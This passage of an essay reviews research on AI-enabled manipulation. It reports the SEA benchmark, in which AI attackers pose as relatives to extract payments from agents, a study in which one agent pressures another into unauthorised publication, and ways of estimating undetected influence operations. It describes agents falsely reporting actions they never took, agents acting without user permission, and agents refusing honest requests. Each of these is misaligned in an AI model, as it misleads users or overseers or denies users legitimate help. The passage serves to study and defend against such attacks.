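These tests would cover only the forgeries that researchers thought of, and publishing them in detail could show real operators which forgeries work. Simulations with many agents are also expensive and can be unrealistic. In the simulated Telegram, for example, all the honest channels sounded alike.

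### Using AI agents as the targets

Experiments on people raise an ethical problem because a realistic test of manipulation may require deceiving someone who has not agreed to it. University of Zurich researchers faced this problem when they tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users without telling them. If the target is an AI agent with a simulated bank account, nobody loses money or trust. Researchers can also rerun the agent from the same starting point with one sentence changed to see what it would otherwise have decided, which no court can do for a human victim.

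Agents themselves are also worth protecting, since payment companies such as Visa and Mastercard are building services that let agents spend their users' money. In November 2026, He, Han and colleagues published *SEA*, a benchmark that measures how well agents resist social engineering. The researchers based its 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, on real fraud cases and checked them with anti-fraud specialists. The tasks cover eight areas of daily life, such as shopping, travel and work.

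In each task, an AI attacker sends messages to an agent while posing as, say, a relative or a colleague of the user. The attacker cannot alter the agent's instructions or tools. It plans to start with a small request, perhaps $50 for parking, and build up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. At the two easier levels, the attacker knows little about the user, and the agent can check the story, for instance by calling the family. At the third level, the attacker knows a lot about the user and the agent has no way to check. At the fourth, accomplices answer the agent's calls and confirm the lie.

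An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information. The table shows results for some of the models on the 160 Chinese tasks. Its last column counts the times an agent claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, without using the tool for it.

| Model | Successful attacks | Suspicious claims that the agent checked | False reports of its own actions |
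|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 9.5% | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 17.9% | 195 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 31.6% | 246 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 9.9% | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 38.8% | 24.7% | 37 |

No model checked more than 32% of the claims. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often and still fell for three-quarters of the attacks, so checking did not guarantee safety. For most models, attack success rates jumped at the third level, where checking became impossible. At the fourth level, an agent that rightly called a relative to check could become more confident in the lie.

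A low rate of successful attacks can mean that an agent refuses everything, so He et al. also gave the agents honest requests from real contacts. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of these. Adding a safety warning to its instructions cut successful attacks from 18.1% to 0.6% but raised refusals of honest requests to 55%. A Qwen3-8B model trained against an AI attacker that kept revising its tasks and tactics refused only 5% of the honest requests, and checked and completed 77.5%. Its training rewarded checking claims as well as refusing to pay.

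The scores depend heavily on the setting. In the English tests, which did not include GPT-6, attack success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%, and the rate against GPT-5.4 rose to 43.1%. When the attacker also used prompt injection in the Chinese tasks, the rate rose to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because the crude commands made the attack easier to recognize. GPT-5.4 was the attacker in every test, so a different attacker might produce a different ranking.

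The benchmark results also support Rando and colleagues' point about human attackers. Attack tasks written by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set written by an AI model. In the AI-written tasks, the attacker tended to ask for too much too soon. However, the models received only a subject and a difficulty level, while people spent about an hour on each task, so the comparison probably understates what AI attackers can do with more guidance.

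### When one agent manipulates another

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, October 2026) proposes a framework for cases in which one agent deceives another. It separates three questions that a deceptive agent may try to blur: who is speaking, what evidence supports the claim, and whether the user has permitted the action. For example, a research service may be truthful about its identity and still have no right to order the publication of a report.

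Boots ran 1,260 simulated episodes with one small model, Qwen3-4B, playing all the roles. The receiving agent had agreed to help prepare a short briefing, and a second agent pushed it to release the briefing without the user's approval. In one version, the second agent asked it to consider the proposal on its merits. In the other, the second agent invoked the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead. Unauthorised requests to publish rose from 26 of 60 in the first version to 58 of 60 in the second, even though the agent's facts were correct in every case.

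The effect is large, but its cause is unclear. The appeal replaced an invitation to consider the merits, so removing that invitation may explain part of the difference. All 60 agents in a control group with no earlier agreement made unauthorised requests, so the appeal may have cancelled some caution that the agreement had introduced, without adding any pressure.

A claim of authority made no measurable difference, but the test had little chance of detecting one. With or without that claim, no agent vouched for the unsupported statement when evidence was missing, and every agent asked to publish when permission was missing.

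In tests of defences, telling agents where each report came from raised the share that made unauthorised requests from 47.5% to 76.25%. Giving them checks on the evidence and on what the user had permitted lowered that share to 15%, and the agents still completed all 80 honest tasks. A separate program blocked every unauthorised request before it took effect, which supports putting the final check outside the model.

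Boots had no human comparison group and does not claim that agents feel obliged to keep promises. Its results are evidence about agents and can, at most, suggest hypotheses about people. Testing whether a lonely widower can resist a false friend would still require human volunteers.

### Counting the operations nobody caught

Research on real operations has a different weakness, because it can only study operations that somebody caught. If careless operators are easier to catch, the known cases will make operators in general look more careless than they are. Detectors trained on those cases may then get better at finding the kind of operation that investigators already find.

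Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method, called capture-recapture, gives a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose that in one year model providers find 40 influence operations and platforms find 30, and that 12 appear on both lists. Platforms found 12 of the providers' 40, or 30%. If they find 30% of all operations, their 30 finds imply a total of

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

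The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different operations, so about 42 remain unseen. Because the overlap is small, the 95% range for the total is roughly 65 to 130 from chance alone.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not change an operation's chance of being on the other. This assumption fails when both groups tend to miss the same operations. If there were another 100 operations so careful that neither group could find them, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 100, although the true number would be 200.

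Sharing tips helps companies catch more operators, but it also makes the estimate too low, so fewer operators seem to remain than actually do. Suppose platforms found four of the 12 shared operations only because a provider had told them where to look. Without the tips, platforms would have found 26 operations, eight of them shared, and the estimate would have been 40 × 26 / 8 = 130.

The estimate can also be too high if the operations that one group finds most easily are the ones the other tends to miss. For example, providers can catch only operators who use their models. If platforms were better at catching operators who run open-weight models on their own machines, the overlap would be unusually small. The estimate also rises if investigators fail to recognise that two reports describe the same operation. If they matched only 10 of the 12, it would rise to 120.

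A third list, such as one from journalists, would help researchers check whether the first two are independent. A platform could also hire a team to run harmless test accounts and count how many of them its own staff find. Neither method would reveal operations of a kind nobody has imagined.

### Which attacks deserve the effort

Some would object that these priorities favour sophisticated attacks that hardly anyone carries out. Most of the influence operations Anthropic described reached few real people, and plenty of fraud succeeds with a simple lie. On this view, researchers should work first on the attacks that do the most damage now and leave undetectable ones for later.

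*SEA* gives some support to prioritising common attacks. Even at the easiest level, where the attacker knew almost nothing about the user and the agent could check the story, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 72.5% of the time. An agent that fails at this level has more urgent problems than statistical indistinguishability. But known operations seem crude partly because crude ones are easier to find. Many simple attacks also call for wider use of existing defences, such as security keys, which takes money and management more than research. The case for putting common attacks first is therefore stronger for security budgets than for research agendas.

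Rando and colleagues worry that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to language models. They fear that another decade of work will produce little progress. Newer models resist typical attacks better, but in their view resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding choose narrow problems with formal definitions. They accept that demonstrating a clear and immediate danger can be worthwhile even when the problem lacks a formal definition.

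Success is easier to measure for some kinds of manipulation than for others. Records show whether an agent sent money without permission, so *SEA* and Boots's experiments can count successes without an AI judge. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether a month of posts from invented citizens distorted a voter's judgement. Researchers risk focusing on payments because they are easy to score, much as they once focused on pixel changes to images.

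Rando and colleagues also report the opposite view, that progress looks slow because the field now works on real security problems instead of artificial ones. On either view, researchers need results that others can repeat. Anyone can download Qwen3-8B and test it again next year, but OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-6, and then nobody outside the company could check the figure of 16.9%.
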